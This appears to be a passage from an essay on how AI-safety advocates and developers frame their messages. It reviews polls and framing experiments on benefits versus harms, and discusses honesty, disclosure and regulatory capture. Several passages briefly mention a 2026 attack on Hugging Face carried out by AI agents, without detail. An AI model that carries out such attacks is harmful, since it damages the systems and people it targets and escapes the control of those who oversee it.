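Sixty-four per cent of respondents thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. The Statement's organizers cited this figure as agreement. It includes the 30 per cent who said "never", so about 34 per cent would accept superhuman AI later. A speaker who demands a halt is therefore addressing two groups of similar size.

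The sponsor was about to campaign for a prohibition, which is a reason to treat the results with care. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some of them. They also readily agreed with proposals that fit together badly, since heavy regulation and treating AI like ordinary software were both among the three most popular approaches. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which ran in the same month, found that 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society. So the worry is real, but that figure can't confirm how many people want a ban.

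Poll results can vary widely with the wording of the question. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters. Most questions made people choose between a policy and the strongest objection to it. A majority supported oversight of AI under every framing, but the size of that majority ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

The people who build AI see its benefits very differently from the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, conducted in June and July 2024, with 2023 surveys of the British public.

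| Opinion | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top of their lists. A speaker who opens with benefits therefore has to persuade much of her audience that there are any, while her audience already agrees about the familiar harms.

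Extinction isn't one of those familiar harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers what worried them most, only 3 per cent named an existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. Some of the other 93 per cent may also have considered extinction a serious danger but worried more about something else, such as fraud. Only about 8 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they answered two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

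### What experiments say about hope and fear

To find out how a message changes what people believe, researchers have to give different messages to similar people. In May 2024 an American team did this with about 3,000 adults. Some read only a short definition of AI. Others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the harms AI could bring to health care, work, education and public safety. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the definition alone.

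| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a good effect on daily life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

(The team reports exactly the same effects, 0.24 and −0.67, on support for developing AI, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.)

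A speaker who wants regulation does better by leading with harm. This also makes people less keen on AI, which hurts speakers who want its benefits and helps those who want it stopped. The benefits article did not reduce support for regulation, so Amodei can probably describe cures without weakening that support. But the article did not increase support either, so the result is no evidence for his idea that hope will move people to deal with the risks.

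The articles in this experiment were about whether AI is good, not why anyone should make it safer. A better test would describe the same safety law to everyone and vary only the reason given for it, with some people hearing about cures, others about deaths prevented, and others about a halt until the technology is safe. No randomised test of this kind appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so all the evidence here is indirect.

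Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested single sentences, one saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems and another that it could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among people given the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those given the frightening one and 58 per cent among those given neither. In a German experiment with 862 people, published in 2026, an article that stressed progress raised trust in AI, but a safety campaigner may not want people to trust AI more.

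The nearest evidence on how people weigh safety against benefits comes from a study of policies rather than speeches. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Everyone first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks. Proposals that aimed at safety beat those that aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points. Safety came out ahead in all seven countries, although in China the difference could have been due to chance. So people tend to choose safety even when they have just read about the benefits. But "innovation" is a vague benefit, and a proposal that promised a treatment for Alzheimer's disease might have done better.

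### Which harm to mention

A speaker who leads with harm must still choose which harm to emphasize. In 2023, many critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines about either extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

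The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still worried them more. In one experiment people did rate the impact of present harms somewhat lower after reading about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi did not replicate this in a larger one. A commentary on the result, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that people should generally assume that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false. That goes further than the experiments, which measured individual opinions, because a person can worry about two risks more easily than a parliament can find time to debate both.

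A speaker can therefore mention extinction without making people care less about other harms, but doing so may not get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should lead with jobs and children instead. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the paper itself places it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

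This method ranks messages against one another, so the message in last place might still persuade people. Participants didn't have to sign a petition or call a representative, and none of the 18 messages led with AI's benefits. The paper attributes the low score to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These explanations come from other research, and the message test didn't check them.

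Trippenbach and colleagues' proposal goes well beyond what they measured. They expect messages about jobs and children to make AI matter more to voters, and politicians to respond with laws that also reduce the larger risks. But a law against chatbots that befriend children would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the advice about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

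In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31 per cent of people in one survey disagreed. Of those, 36 per cent thought other problems were more important, 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought it was not a threat yet. Only 9 per cent of those who disagreed, or fewer than 3 per cent of everyone surveyed, mentioned AI's benefits. Hearing more about benefits such as cures would probably have changed few of their minds, because most objected that the danger was remote or exaggerated.

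The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after all of these studies, makes it harder to call the danger remote. Engagious, a research firm, used the attack in focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions on dials. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the attack, then future catastrophes. This order is sensible because each step makes the next easier to believe. But the groups were not a randomised experiment, so nobody can tell whether the order made the difference or the attack would have been just as persuasive at the beginning.

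### Whether it is honest to lead with another reason

A campaigner who worries about extinction but talks to voters about chatbots is not necessarily deceiving them. Nobody can say everything at once, and it is reasonable to begin with what the listener cares about. For example, a vegetarian who worries about animals may tell a friend that beans are cheap. John Rawls allowed people to argue from beliefs they don't share, provided they do it sincerely and without manipulation. But the reason they give must be true, and listeners shouldn't discover later that they have agreed to more than they were told.

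A fair test of a public explanation is whether the listener would withdraw her support if she learned what the speaker had left out. Suppose a campaigner asks a mother to sign a petition about chatbots and children. If the petition asks only for rules that protect children, she gets what she signed for, whatever else the campaigner hopes it will lead to. If it also asks for a ban on training large models, the campaigner should tell her before she signs.

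True stories can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot makes such deaths seem more common than they may be. They still think vivid stories of present harm are useful for raising AI as a political issue, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who tells such a story should say how often such harm happens, or admit that nobody knows, to avoid relying on listeners to overestimate the danger.

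Someone who wants AI built may honestly lead with its harms, as Amodei did for years, if he believes they are real. But people who hear only about the dangers will tend to assume he wants to stop the technology, and may back his proposals for that reason. So he should say early on that he is building it. He should also say roughly how much risk he would accept for the benefits, because a listener who would accept far less may not want the same law.

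Someone who wants AI stopped may lead with its later benefits only if she wants them. If she would allow superintelligence once researchers could make it safe, she can honestly tell a patient who hopes AI will find a cure that waiting protects that cure. She should add that he may die before it arrives. If she thinks no safeguard could ever be good enough, she can't tell him the cure will come later, because he will take that as a promise. She can still tell him that more limited AI may find the treatment he needs, if she believes it.

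Someone who never wants superintelligence can sign the Statement on Superintelligence without lying, because it contains no promise that anyone will lift the ban. But if he defends the ban on television as temporary, he should want it to end.

### Suspicion and disclosure

Many people already doubt the motives of AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues describe surveys of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, in which 42 per cent said that developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent said that they do. Campaigners face suspicion too. *Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023 *Nature* called talk of existential risk "fearmongering", and that critics in the *Washington Post* thought it sounded more like religion than research.

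| How the speaker begins | What listeners may suspect | What she could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| With the benefits | She is marketing a product | What she earns if it sells, and how likely she thinks a disaster is |
| With the harms, while building AI herself | She wants rules that hurt her competitors, or is advertising how powerful her product is | The exact rules she asks lawmakers for, and what they would cost her and smaller firms |
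| With a demand to stop | She dislikes the technology whatever its risks | Which kinds of AI she would allow, and what would make her support lifting the ban |

None of these suspicions shows that the speaker is wrong. Someone who sells fire extinguishers can be right about fires. But listeners who can't check the facts have to decide how far to trust the speaker, and knowing what the speaker stands to gain helps them decide.

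The suspicion in the second row is of regulatory capture, in which companies get regulators to serve them instead of the public. An AI developer can't answer it by describing his motives, since a cynical developer would describe the same ones. He would do better to support rules that bind the largest companies and exempt small ones. He could also publish every draft his lobbyists show to lawmakers. If Anthropic had done this, nobody would have needed a leak to learn that the bill it was promoting was weaker than Amodei's public proposals.

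Campaigners for a halt should also disclose who pays them, but money is seldom the main worry. Their critics suspect that they will find a new objection whenever developers meet the old one. Campaigners can answer this by writing down, before the research is done, which results would satisfy them. Those who want superintelligence never to exist should say so, even though they will lose the support of people who only want to postpone it.

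Disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment in 2005 in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the exaggeration, but not by enough, so they did worse than people whose advisers had disclosed nothing.

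Besides bias, people hold AI's unintended consequences against those who build it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, which draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, finds that they view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI research is causing unintended consequences. A company does nothing about that belief by publishing its shareholdings, but it could report its accidents promptly and let outsiders confirm that it has fixed the causes. That would give people some evidence of care, whichever reason the company offers for its safety work.
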